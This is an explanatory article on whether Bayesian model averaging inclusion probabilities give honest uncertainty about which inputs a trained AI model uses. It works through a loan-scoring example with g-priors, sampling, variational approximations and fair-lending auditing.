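# Can Bayesian model averaging report honest uncertainty about which inputs an AI model relies on?

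## What it means for a model to rely on an input

Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for drawing conclusions from many models rather than one. An analyst fits a separate model to each subset of the inputs, weights the models by how well they explain the data, and averages the results. The method also gives each input an inclusion probability, which is the total weight of the models that contain it. Statisticians mostly use these probabilities to study which measured quantities help explain something in the world, such as why some economies grow faster than others.

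People who audit or explain an AI system already have a model and want to know which of its inputs it uses. Whether they can treat an inclusion probability of 80% for some input as an answer, with its uncertainty included, depends on what "use" means and on what would make the 80% honest.

### A trained model as a fixed function

During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of past examples. When training ends the numbers stop moving, and what remains is a fixed function, written f: the same inputs always give the same output. (Some systems add deliberate randomness at the end. For those, f can stand for the probabilities they compute before the random draw.)

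The running example is a loan-scoring model that a lender has trained on records of past borrowers, each labelled by whether the borrower repaid. The model takes two inputs, the applicant's income (x1) and the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood (x2), and returns a score, f(x1, x2). In the lender's records, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.95. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. At 0.95, few applicants have a high income and live in a poor neighbourhood, or the reverse.

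A model relies on an input to the extent that its output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. For neighbourhood wealth (x2), this means holding income fixed, varying x2, and recording the score. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output, and they distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the program. Entering a different x2 does not change where the person lives, and the program accepts any pair of values for income and x2, even though the two are related in the real world.

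Dependence can be a yes-or-no matter. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define f as not depending on input j if some function g of the remaining inputs gives the same output as f everywhere. This definition involves only the function, not the data. They also define a local version, which applies near a single case. For example, a loan model might ignore neighbourhood wealth (x2) for applicants below a certain income and use it for those above. The model then depends on x2 overall, but a low earner's score does not.

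Reliance also comes in degrees, so saying only that a model relies on an input can mislead. If moving x2 across its whole range shifts the score by a thousandth of a point, the model depends on x2, but the dependence hardly matters. One measure that Raskutti and colleagues give is the largest difference in output between any two cases that differ only in input j. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead scramble an input so that it carries no information about the outcome, then divide the model's expected error after scrambling by its expected error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error.

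Their ratio measures the effect on accuracy, though, which can differ from the effect on the model's output. Suppose a model has learned to use an input that is unrelated to the outcome and to everything else. Its scores change whenever that input changes, but scrambling the input does not reduce accuracy, because the input never contributed any. The ratio is 1, even though applicants get different scores because of an irrelevant input. From here on, "reliance" means the change in output.

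### Why an auditor needs to know which input the model uses

If one version of the loan model scored applicants on income alone and another on neighbourhood wealth alone, the two would give most applicants similar scores. They would disagree about applicants such as a well-paid nurse in a poor district or a low-income tenant in a rich one, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

A rejected loan applicant also wants to know what to change. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested this on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, a way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. The "interventional" version breaks the links between inputs, while the "observational" version follows the correlations in the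 data. They then set up to ten top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. Changing features in the interventional order lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because the observational ranking also gave credit to features that the model does not use but that correlate with ones it does, and changing those has no effect on its output.

The question also matters legally in the United States. On April 22, 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective July 21, that no longer recognises liability for the unequal effects of lending practices, according to Husch Blackwell's law-firm summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged it in federal court on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump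 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule's commentary leaves an exception. The law still covers criteria that look neutral to the extent that they act as proxies for protected traits, according to another firm's summary, Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B*. Where districts are racially segregated, neighbourhood wealth is an obvious candidate. An auditor who has to judge whether a criterion acts as a proxy must first establish that the model uses it.

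### Questions A, B and C

"Which inputs matter?" can mean at least three different questions, and much of the trouble with inclusion probabilities comes from reporting the answer to one as the answer to another.

- **Question A:** which inputs predict the outcome in the population?
- **Question B:** which inputs does this trained model use?
- **Question C:** which inputs would the models use that the same data could have produced?

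In the loan example, question A is about borrowers and repayment, and it would have an answer even if the lender had never built a model. Question B is only about f. Question C is about the other models the lender might have ended up with.

Question A needs one refinement, because an input can predict the outcome by itself or only in combination with other inputs. If two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is whether they differ, knowing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, as Raskutti and colleagues point out with the same example, but knowing both determines it. Correlated inputs produce the opposite pattern. If income predicts repayment, neighbourhood wealth will almost certainly predict it too, but may add nothing for a lender who already knows the income.

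The answers to questions A and B differ most when one input duplicates another. In the extreme case, x2 equals x1 in every record. Raskutti and colleagues consider the function that averages the two. Neither input adds predictive information once the other is known, yet the function depends on both. For example, it gives 0 for the pair (0, 0) and 1 for the pair (2, 0). Janzing and colleagues consider the function that returns x1 and ignores x2. The two functions agree on every record but have different answers to question B. More records of the same kind could not distinguish them, because that would require a pair such as (2, 0), in which the inputs differ. The problem is less severe at a correlation of 0.95 because the inputs then differ in some records, but only those records can distinguish the functions.

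Methods that account for correlations in the data can therefore credit an input that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model on American health-survey data from 25,535 people. It used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index still received some credit in the observational Shapley values because it correlates with the inputs that the model did use.

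They do not call such methods wrong, because they think the choice depends on whether one wants to be true to the model (roughly question B) or true to the data (roughly question A). In a second experiment they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the observational values recovered more of the 40. That suits a biologist looking for genes to test, who has no particular interest in one fitted model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts Aas, Jullum and Løland's objection that intervening on correlated inputs evaluates a model at points that never occur in real data. The objection matters when someone wants a single number for how much a model relies on an input, because implausible applicants can dominate that number. It matters much less for the yes-or-no question of whether the model relies on the input at all, since f still returns a score for an implausible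 applicant.

Published work often slips from B to A. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents this in business research, where researchers turn statements about how a model's predictions vary with its inputs into statements about real outcomes, usually without noting the change.

Question C arises because training is partly random. Even if a lender fixes the data, the inputs and the type of model, noise in the data, the random seed or the starting weights can produce a different f on another run, as *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains. The resulting models can differ in which inputs they rely on, which is what an auditor cares about. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every data point, although gender influenced one model's decisions and the other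 relied on variables such as income and tax history.

Fisher and colleagues answer question C with a range. They collect all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's (the near-optimal set, or Rashomon set) and report the lowest and highest reliance on an input among them. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had its scores but not the model, so they studied a broad class of models that predict the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. Because this conclusion answers question B, about COMPAS itself, they state the assumption it requires, that at least one well-performing model in the class relies on those inputs to the same degree as COMPAS does. An auditor with access to f does not need this assumption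 and can test reliance by changing the inputs directly.

### Some statistical vocabulary

A *prior* is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the data, and a *posterior* is the probability they assign after seeing them. Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds by multiplying the prior odds by how many times as probable the data are if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, if the prior odds are even and the data are four times as probable if the claim is true, the posterior odds are four to one, which is a probability of 80%.

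*Linear regression* predicts an outcome with a weighted sum of the inputs. In the loan case, the prediction is b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2. The weights b1 and b2, called coefficients, give the change in the prediction when the corresponding input increases by one unit and the other stays fixed. The usual procedure chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors.

*R-squared* measures how well such a model fits, as the share of the outcome's variance that its predictions account for. At 0 the model does no better than always guessing the average, and at 1 it fits every point. Two regressions, one on income and one on neighbourhood wealth, can have almost the same R-squared even though they use different inputs.

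### Honest uncertainty as calibration

The yes-or-no form of question B has a definite answer for any one model. The loan model either depends on x2 or does not, so a probability of 80% describes what someone knows about the model. Judging whether such probabilities are honest requires checking many of them together. The standard is calibration, which *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains through weather forecasting. It should rain on about 30% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

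In a hypothetical example of the check, a researcher simulates 200 lending populations, so the true answer to question A is known for each. The researcher trains one model per population, using a procedure that sometimes drops an input, and inspects each model to find the true answer to question B. A method assigns the claim that neighbourhood wealth (x2) matters a probability of 20% in half of the cases and 80% in the rest. The researcher then counts how often the claim is true, first taking "matters" to mean that x2 helps predict repayment once income is known, and then taking it to mean that the trained model uses x2.

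| Stated probability | Cases | Claim true for question A | Claim true for question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 21 | 45 |
| 80% | 100 | 79 | 52 |

With 100 cases in each row, chance alone would typically move the counts by about four. The same probabilities are well calibrated as answers to question A but badly overconfident as answers to question B, where claims given 80% probability are true about half of the time. Reported uncertainty is therefore honest only if it is calibrated for the question that the reader believes it answers.

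Golchian and Wright (2025) ran the same kind of check in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*. They repeated a simulated experiment 1,000 times and counted how often their 95% intervals for an input's importance contained the true value. They took the true value to be the average importance over many retrainings, so the check addresses question C. They also cite earlier work by Molnar and colleagues on intervals that treat the model as fixed. Such intervals can be sound for question B but are too narrow for question A, which concerns the process that generated the data.

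Following the rules of Bayesian probability does not guarantee calibration. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster always *expects* to be well calibrated, whatever the track record, and he regarded this as an embarrassment for the theory. Under mild conditions, the forecasts are calibrated in the long run if the forecaster's family of models includes the true process and the prior rules out no part of that family. Simulation-based calibration also depends on the assumed model. A researcher draws true values from the prior, generates data from them, computes posteriors and checks that they cover the true values as often as they should. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) notes that passing this test shows only that the computation is right under the assumed model, which may be too simple to describe the true process.

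If half of all loan models use neighbourhood wealth, a method that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but useless to an auditor. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, note that a prior which has learned nothing from the data can pass the usual calibration test. They therefore also look for sharpness, preferring the calibrated method with the smallest regions of uncertainty. For question B, anyone who can run f on inputs of their choosing can check both properties directly, by finding out what f depends on and comparing that with the stated probabilities. They don't need to know anything about how borrowers repay.

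## How Bayesian model averaging computes inclusion probabilities

An analyst first assigns a prior probability to each subset of the inputs and a prior distribution to its coefficients. The analyst then calculates how probable the data are under each subset, multiplies the result by the subset's prior probability, and rescales the products to sum to 1. These are the weights used to compute an inclusion probability. In the loan example below, the data are the lender's repayment records. The calculation doesn't use the trained model f.

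Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, traces Bayesian model averaging to a 1978 book by the economist Edward Leamer. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models*, advocated it, arguing that analysts who pick one regression and ignore the others understate their uncertainty. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, made the same case in a tutorial and gave examples in which averaging predicted new data better.

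### Subsets and their priors

A set of p candidate inputs has 2^p subsets, because each input is either in or out. The loan example has four: neither input, income (x1) alone, neighbourhood wealth (x2) alone, and both. Thirteen inputs give 8,192 subsets, and thirty give more than a billion. Each subset defines one candidate model, a linear regression with a constant and the inputs in that subset.

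The analyst needs a prior over the subsets. The simplest choice gives every subset the same probability, 1/2^p, so each input starts with an inclusion probability of one half.

The analyst also needs a prior over the coefficients within each subset. An input's coefficient is exactly 0 in subsets that leave the input out and can take a range of values in subsets that include it. Across all the subsets, the prior for one coefficient is therefore a lump of probability at 0 plus a broad spread around it. Statisticians call this a "spike and slab" prior. *spikeslab* (Ishwaran, Kogalur and Rao, 2010) credits the name to Mitchell and Beauchamp (1988). An inclusion probability is the posterior probability that the coefficient belongs to the slab.

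The spike is an assumption that not everyone accepts. In a comment printed with the 1999 tutorial, David Draper asked why statisticians select variables in regression at all. He fitted a regression with all 13 inputs to the tutorial's data on men's body fat. Its 90% prediction intervals covered about 86% of new cases, which was better than the standard selection methods but not better than averaging. One alternative to the spike keeps every input and uses a prior that pulls small coefficients towards 0 without setting them to 0. This approach doesn't produce inclusion probabilities directly, because it never excludes an input. Steel also describes a compromise by George and McCulloch, who replace the spike with a very narrow distribution around 0. An excluded input is then one whose coefficient is negligible, which is probably closer to what most people have in mind.

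### The g-prior and the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood of a subset of inputs is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over its coefficients under their prior. A subset with more inputs can fit more patterns, but its prior is spread over more possible coefficients, most of which predict the actual data badly. An extra input therefore raises the marginal likelihood only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the wider spread of the prior.

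The slab must therefore have a definite width. A flat prior over all numbers has no fixed total, so an analyst could multiply it by any constant, and the subset's weight would change by the same factor. A flat prior is harmless for quantities that all the candidate models share, such as the constant term and the error variance, because the arbitrary factor cancels.

Most work on linear regression uses a prior that Arnold Zellner proposed in 1986, the g-prior. For the coefficients in a subset it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance

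g · σ² · (XᵀX)⁻¹

where σ² is the error variance and X is the table of the subset's inputs with their averages subtracted. Without the g, this expression is the sampling covariance of the ordinary least-squares estimates, so g states how much wider the prior is than the uncertainty in the data. At g = 1 the prior carries as much information as the whole data set. At g = n, where n is the number of records, it carries as much as a single record. The prior also pulls the coefficients towards 0, by multiplying each least-squares estimate by g/(1 + g). At g = 100 that is a reduction of about 1%.

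The g-prior is popular largely because it makes the average over coefficients an exact formula. Liang, Paulo and colleagues (2008), in *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, give it as a Bayes factor, the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Here the comparison is with the empty subset, which predicts the same average value for everyone:

B = (1 + g)^((n − 1 − k)/2) / (1 + g(1 − R²))^((n − 1)/2)

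In this formula k is the number of inputs in the subset and R² is the R-squared of the subset's regression. The data enter only through n and R². The formula is easier to read after a rearrangement:

B = (1 + g)^(−k/2) × [(1 + g) / (1 + g(1 − R²))]^((n − 1)/2)

The first factor penalizes larger models. Each additional input divides the weight by the square root of 1 + g, or about 10 when g is 100. The second factor grows with R², and grows faster when there are more records.

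The posterior probability of a subset S is its prior probability times its Bayes factor, divided by the same product summed over all subsets:

P(S | data) = P(S) · B(S) / Σ P(T) · B(T), summing over every subset T

The inclusion probability of input j is the sum of P(S | data) over the subsets S that contain j.

### The loan example worked through

Suppose the lender has 100 records and the outcome is the share of each loan that the borrower repaid. Linear regression suits this kind of outcome better than a yes or no. Income alone gives an R² of 0.50, neighbourhood wealth alone gives 0.46, and the two together give 0.5004, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.95 between the inputs. The analyst sets g = n = 100 and gives the four subsets of inputs equal prior probability.

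For income alone, k is 1, and the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor is 49 × ln 101 − 49.5 × ln 51 = 226.1409 − 194.6254 = 31.5155. The Bayes factor is therefore e^31.5155, or about 48.6 trillion. The same steps give the other rows.

| Subset | R² | Bayes factor against the empty subset | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0 | 1 | about 0 |
| Income (x1) | 0.50 | 48.6 trillion | 0.887 |
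| Neighbourhood wealth (x2) | 0.46 | 1.16 trillion | 0.021 |
| Both | 0.5004 | 5.03 trillion | 0.092 |

The Bayes factors sum to 54.8 trillion, and because the prior is uniform, each model's posterior probability is its Bayes factor divided by that total. Income appears in the second and fourth rows, so its inclusion probability is 0.887 + 0.092 = 0.979. For neighbourhood wealth the sum is 0.021 + 0.092 = 0.113.

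Neighbourhood wealth has a low inclusion probability, even though it accounts for 46% of the variance by itself, because adding it to a regression that already includes income raises R² by only 0.0004. That improvement multiplies the weight by 1.04, while the penalty for the extra input divides it by 10. The larger subset would need an R² of about 0.523 to match the smaller one's weight.

### How far the priors move the answer

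Both g = 100 and the uniform prior are assumptions that did not come from the lender's records. The table below repeats the calculation for other values of g and for a second common prior, which divides probability equally among subset sizes and then equally among the subsets of each size. With two inputs, this prior gives the subset of both inputs a probability of 1/3 and each single-input subset 1/6.

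| g | x1, subsets equally probable | x2, subsets equally probable | x1, sizes equally probable | x2, sizes equally probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Income's inclusion probability stays high throughout, while neighbourhood wealth's ranges from 0.03 to 0.63 on the same 100 records. The extreme rows are unusual choices, but an ordinary user could encounter the difference between 0.11 and 0.19 without noticing. According to its manual, *bmaregress*, the averaging command in the statistics package Stata, defaults to the equal-sizes prior and a g equal to the larger of n and p². In the loan example, those defaults give g = 100 and an inclusion probability of 0.19 for neighbourhood wealth.

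The choice of g matters most when the evidence is weak. For a single candidate input with an R² of 0.05 in 100 records, g = 100 gives a Bayes factor of 1.23, slightly in favour of including the input, and an inclusion probability of 0.55. At g = 10,000 the Bayes factor drops to 0.13 and the inclusion probability to 0.11. As g grows without limit, the Bayes factor goes to 0 and the empty subset is favoured whatever the data are, which Liang and colleagues call Bartlett's paradox. A wide prior is therefore not neutral, though an analyst might choose one because it seems to commit to less. The paradox is unlikely to affect income in the loan example, because g would have to exceed about 10^29 before the empty subset became more probable than the subset containing income.

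They also describe a problem with small samples. With g fixed, the Bayes factor cannot exceed (1 + g)^((n − 1 − k)/2), even for a subset that fits the data perfectly. With five records, two inputs and g = 5, the limit is 6. To fix both problems, they treat g as unknown and give it its own prior, so that the data help determine it. The results then depend less on one arbitrary number, though the analyst must still choose the prior on g.

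The prior on model size is as influential as g when there are many inputs. Under the uniform prior, an analyst with 67 candidate inputs expects about 33 of them to belong in the model, because there are far more medium-sized subsets than small ones. Many economists who study growth instead set the expected size at 7, which gives each input a prior probability of about 0.10 rather than 0.50. Steel suspects that the number 7 may go back to the limits of earlier computing. Adding dozens of irrelevant candidates does not make the analysis more cautious about the rest if every input has the same fixed prior probability. But if that probability is unknown and the data help to set it, as in the equal-sizes prior, inclusion probabilities fall as irrelevant candidates accumulate.

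Doubling the prior odds of a subset doubles its posterior odds, whether there are a hundred records or a million. With more records, most inclusion probabilities move close to 0 or 1, where doubling the odds barely changes them. But if an input's inclusion probability stays near the middle, the prior still affects it as much as it did with fewer records.

Predictive accuracy can't always settle which prior to use, either. Steel reports that Moser and Hofmarcher compared three priors on subsets using data on economic growth in Africa. The priors led to similar predictive performance but very different inclusion probabilities. Researchers have many default priors to choose from. Porwal and Raftery (2022) compared eight priors on subsets from the literature, in combination with three priors on coefficients. An inclusion probability is hard to interpret unless its author also reports the priors,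 and preferably the results under a few others. Readers also need to check the definition of g. *rmsBMA* (Beck, 2026), a guide to a recent software package, defines g as the reciprocal of the quantity used here, so the loan example's setting of 100 would be 0.01.

### Searching when there are too many subsets

Listing every subset soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Stata lists them all by default for up to 12 inputs when g is fixed, but doesn't allow this for more than 24 inputs. With 24, there are already 16.8 million subsets. Raftery and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The first, "Occam's window", averages over only a small set of well-supported subsets. The second, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes a random walk among the subsets that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability.

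A common version of the walk starts at some subset and picks one input at random. It proposes removing the input if the subset contains it and adding it otherwise. If the new subset has a higher posterior weight than the current one, the walk moves there. If the weight is lower, the walk moves with probability equal to the new weight divided by the current one. The algorithm needs only this ratio, so it doesn't have to compute the sum over all 2^p subsets.

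In the loan example, a walk at income alone accepts a proposal to add neighbourhood wealth about one time in ten, since 5.03/48.6 is 0.10. It practically never accepts dropping income, because the empty subset that would remain has almost no posterior probability. From the subset with both inputs, it always accepts dropping neighbourhood wealth and accepts dropping income 23% of the time. Over a long run, 89% of its steps are at income alone, which matches that subset's posterior probability.

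The analyst estimates an input's inclusion probability as the fraction of steps at which that input was present. Barbieri and Berger (2004) point out in *Optimal Predictive Model Selection* that this is often much easier than estimating the probability of each subset. With 30 inputs and 10,000 steps, the walk will miss nearly all of the billion subsets, but it can still estimate the 30 inclusion probabilities reasonably well.

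The estimates are reliable only if the walk moves freely among the subsets. To get from income alone to neighbourhood wealth alone, it has to pass through the subset with both, which has enough weight in the loan example to make the crossing feasible. If that subset had a billionth of the weight of either of the other two, a run of Stata's default length (12,500 steps, of which Stata discards the first 2,500) would almost certainly never cross. The software would then report an inclusion probability near 1 for one input and near 0 for the other, and a different starting point could reverse them. In another comment printed with the 1999 tutorial, Merlise Clyde recounted that researchers' samplers had got stuck around one group of models in high-dimensional problems with correlated inputs. Running several walks from different starting points is a simple check, though it can miss a region that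 none of them finds.

### Why faster approximations can distort the result

Variational methods replace the random walk with an optimisation, which can be much faster. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions over subsets and finds the member that best matches the posterior. In the usual family, each input j is included independently with probability ρj. After fitting, the analyst takes ρj as the inclusion probability for input j.

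However, inputs are rarely independent in the posterior. In the loan example, neighbourhood wealth is much more likely to be in the model if income is out. The standard way of fitting the coins also penalises them heavily for giving probability to subsets that the posterior practically rules out, and only lightly for missing subsets that it allows. If the coin for income came up "out" 2% of the time, both coins would sometimes come up "out" together, and that empty subset has a posterior probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. The best fit avoids this by always including income, which gives inclusion probabilities of 1.000 for income and 0.094 for neighbourhood wealth, compared with the exact 0.979 and 0.113. The errors are small here, but the approximation leaves out the 2% chance that neighbourhood wealth belongs in the model without income. If the posterior were split evenly between the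 two inputs, the same method would pick one of them and report that it was almost certainly in the model.

In 2012, Carbonetto and Stephens found this kind of inaccuracy in inclusion probabilities when inputs were correlated, and they attributed it to the approximation's assumption that each input is included independently. In *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026) keep that assumption but change the optimisation objective. Their method is "collapsed" because it averages out the coefficients exactly, as in the formulas above, and approximates only the distribution over subsets.

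At each step the computer draws N subsets from the current coins. It gives each one a weight equal to its joint probability with the data divided by the probability that the coins gave it. A subset that the coins neglect but the data support therefore gets a large weight. The new objective is

1/(1 − α) × the expected value of log[(1/N) Σ w^(1 − α)]

where w stands for the weights and α is a number between 0 and 1 that damps the largest of them. With N = 1 this is the standard objective. As N grows, coins that leave out well-supported subsets score worse. Mai and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the largest error in any inclusion probability is at most a constant times √(α + 1/(Nα)). If α shrinks at the right rate, the bound falls in proportion to N^(−1/4), and the fitted probabilities converge on the exact ones even when the inputs are dependent. As a guarantee this is weak,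 since halving the bound takes 16 times as many draws, but it is a worst case, and actual convergence may be faster.

Their experiments support the change. They simulated 50 data sets with 30 correlated inputs and 50 with 1,000, and compared the fitted probabilities with those from long random walks. All four versions of the new method had smaller errors than the standard objective in both settings. With 1,000 inputs, the standard objective often put an input's probability near 0 or 1 when the random walk gave a less certain probability. The new versions were also faster, averaging 10 to 16 seconds against 35. On the body-fat data, they compared the results with exact probabilities computed from all 8,192 subsets, and the new versions again had smaller errors.

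With 5,000 simulated inputs, they had no suitable reference for the inclusion probabilities, so they measured how well the method recovered the relevant inputs and the underlying signal. For a data set of 4,088 genes and 71 observations, they could judge the method only by its predictive performance, and their diagnostics for a further correction step were poor. An approximation's inclusion probabilities are hardest to check on the largest problems, where people most need it. Even a perfect approximation would only reproduce the posterior, which still depends on the priors.

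### What the probability leaves out

An inclusion probability reflects how strong the evidence is that an input's coefficient isn't exactly 0, not how large its effect is. With g = n and even prior odds, a single candidate input that accounts for 5% of the variance in 100 records has an inclusion probability of 0.55, as above. One that accounts for only 0.1% of the variance in 100,000 records has a Bayes factor above 10^19 and an inclusion probability of practically 1, even though it matters far less for predicting the outcome.

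Beck therefore lists the average coefficient separately from the inclusion probability. The guide also repeats a widely used scale from Raftery, on which an inclusion probability between 0.50 and 0.75 is weak evidence for an input, up to 0.95 is positive, up to 0.99 is strong, and anything higher is very strong. Income's 0.979 counts as strong. These labels describe the evidence that an input belongs in the regression, not the input's influence.

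The average coefficient may also not describe anything useful, because a coefficient's meaning can change with the other inputs in the model (Banner and Higgs, 2017). In the loan example, with both inputs and the outcome measured in standard deviations, the coefficient of neighbourhood wealth is 0.67 when it is the only input and 0.07 when income is also present. The first value describes how repayment differs between rich and poor districts, and the second describes how it differs between districts for people with the same income. The average over the two subsets that include neighbourhood wealth is 0.18, which describes neither difference.

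Every inclusion probability also depends on the list of candidate models. If the lender had never recorded income, the list would contain only the empty subset and neighbourhood wealth, whose Bayes factor of 1.16 trillion would put its inclusion probability within a trillionth of 1. With income recorded, that probability was 0.11, even though neighbourhood wealth has the same relation to repayment in both cases. Steel gives a real example from research on economic growth. Earlier papers that considered few models had concluded that institutions were the only robust driver of development, or that trade was the dominant one. Later work averaged over a broader list and found support for institutions, trade and geography together.

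The form of the candidate models also limits which relationships the method can find. In the earlier example of two coins, where the outcome is whether they differ, a linear regression has an R² of essentially 0. With 100 tosses and g = 100, each coin gets an inclusion probability of only about 0.09. An analyst can find the relationship by adding a model that includes the product of the two inputs, but averaging cannot supply a model that the analyst didn't think to add. When all the candidate models are wrong, the weights can also become overconfident.

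### The median probability rule

Sometimes a user needs one regression instead of an average, such as a lender who will apply the same formula to thousands of applicants. For this case, Barbieri and Berger proposed the median probability model, which keeps every input whose inclusion probability is at least 0.5 and drops the others. They showed that the more obvious choice, the subset with the highest posterior probability, is often not the best for prediction.

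The most probable subset and the median probability model can differ. Suppose the posterior gives a probability of 0.40 to input a alone, 0.30 to a and b, and 0.30 to a, b and c. The most probable subset is a alone. The inclusion probabilities are 1 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.30 for c, so the median probability model contains a and b. It lies between the smallest and largest subsets, which helps explain why its predictions tend to stay close to those of the full average.

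Barbieri and Berger proved that, in certain cases, the median probability model has the lowest expected squared prediction error of any single model. One case is uncorrelated inputs, with priors under which an input's estimated coefficient does not depend on which other inputs are in the model. Another is a nested sequence like the one above, where each subset adds an input to the one before, also with conditions on the priors. They called their restrictions "fairly severe". The proofs concern prediction, so the threshold of 0.5 does not separate inputs that matter from inputs that don't.

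For the loan records, with g = 100 and a prior that makes all subsets equally probable, the rule and the most probable subset both keep income and drop neighbourhood wealth. With g = 1 and the same prior, the inclusion probability of neighbourhood wealth is 0.497, so the rule drops it. If the prior instead makes all subset sizes equally probable, the inclusion probability is 0.630 and the rule keeps it. When several inputs are near-copies of each other, the rule can drop all of them even if the regression needs one.

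## Inclusion probabilities computed from the training labels

The most direct way to apply Bayesian model averaging to an AI system is to run it on the inputs and labels that trained the system. The analyst computes the inclusion probabilities and reads a high one as a sign that the trained model uses that input. But these probabilities are relevant to question A, which inputs help predict the outcome, and the analyst is using them to answer question B, which inputs this trained model uses.

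*Which Text Matters* (2026), which applies the method to central bank communication, defines an inclusion probability as the evidence that a term belongs in the model. "The model" here is the regression that the analyst fits to the outcome. Someone auditing a loan-scoring system could easily take it to mean the lender's model instead.

### Two lenders with the same records

Suppose two lenders have copies of the same 100 repayment records, but one deploys a model that scores applicants only on income (x1) and the other deploys a model that scores them only on neighbourhood wealth (x2). An auditor runs Bayesian model averaging on each lender's records, with g = 100 and equal prior probability for every subset of inputs. Both lenders get the same inclusion probabilities, 0.98 for income and 0.11 for neighbourhood wealth, because their records are the same.

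| Claim | Inclusion probability | True of the income model? | True of the neighbourhood model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses income | 0.98 | Yes | No |
| The model uses neighbourhood wealth | 0.11 | No | Yes |

For the income model, both figures support the correct conclusions. For the neighbourhood model, the auditor would give odds of about 47 to 1 in favour of a false claim and about 8 to 1 against a true one. A fair-lending auditor would also want to catch the neighbourhood model most.

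More records would make this worse. If neighbourhood wealth adds nothing once income is known, 10,000 records (with g = 10,000) would typically lower its inclusion probability to about 0.01 and raise income's to almost 1. These probabilities would answer question A very well, but as a description of the neighbourhood model they would be both nearly certain and wrong.

An inclusion probability depends on the inputs, the labels and the priors, but not on the trained model f. An auditor could replace f with any other function, including one that gives every applicant the same score, and the inclusion probability would not change. Better priors and longer random walks can't fix this, because they only improve the answer to question A.

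To work out from the records how probable it is that f uses an input, the auditor needs to know how the lender produced f. Suppose the lender chose its inputs by the median probability rule, with the auditor's own priors. The model then ignores neighbourhood wealth, because that input's inclusion probability, 0.11, is below the rule's threshold of 0.5. If the lender instead fitted an ordinary least-squares regression to both inputs, neighbourhood wealth gets a coefficient of 0.07 (with all variables in standard deviations), so the model uses it slightly. The correct probability that f uses neighbourhood wealth is therefore 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, rather than 0.11.

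Models that fit the same data equally well but use different inputs are common. The two credit-scoring models described earlier are one example. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes another from cancer research, in which different types of classifiers reached similar accuracy on the same gene-expression data, but their top-ranked genes differed substantially.

### When the labels would be a fair guide

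An auditor could reasonably apply label-based probabilities to the trained model f only if f is close to the true regression function (the average outcome for each combination of inputs), the inputs are nearly independent, and there are many records. Averaging would then put probabilities near 1 on the inputs that matter and near 0 on the rest, provided that the candidate models can represent the true function. Because f is close to that function, it would respond to much the same inputs.

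Neural networks can depart systematically from the true function. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data sets from two underlying features. The "core" feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and the "shortcut" feature less often, for example 85%. They mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut easier to extract by scaling it up, in some runs to 64 times the size of the core feature. After training networks on 3,200 examples, they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with the statistically optimal classifier's. When the shortcut was easy enough to extract, networks relied on it more than on the more predictive core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

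Linear models in the same experiments were almost unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. The candidate models in standard Bayesian model averaging are linear, so they are a poor guide to how nonlinear models behave here. The bias also appears outside artificial data. Hermann and colleagues found that the background in photographs of birds influenced an image classifier more than the background's predictive value justified.

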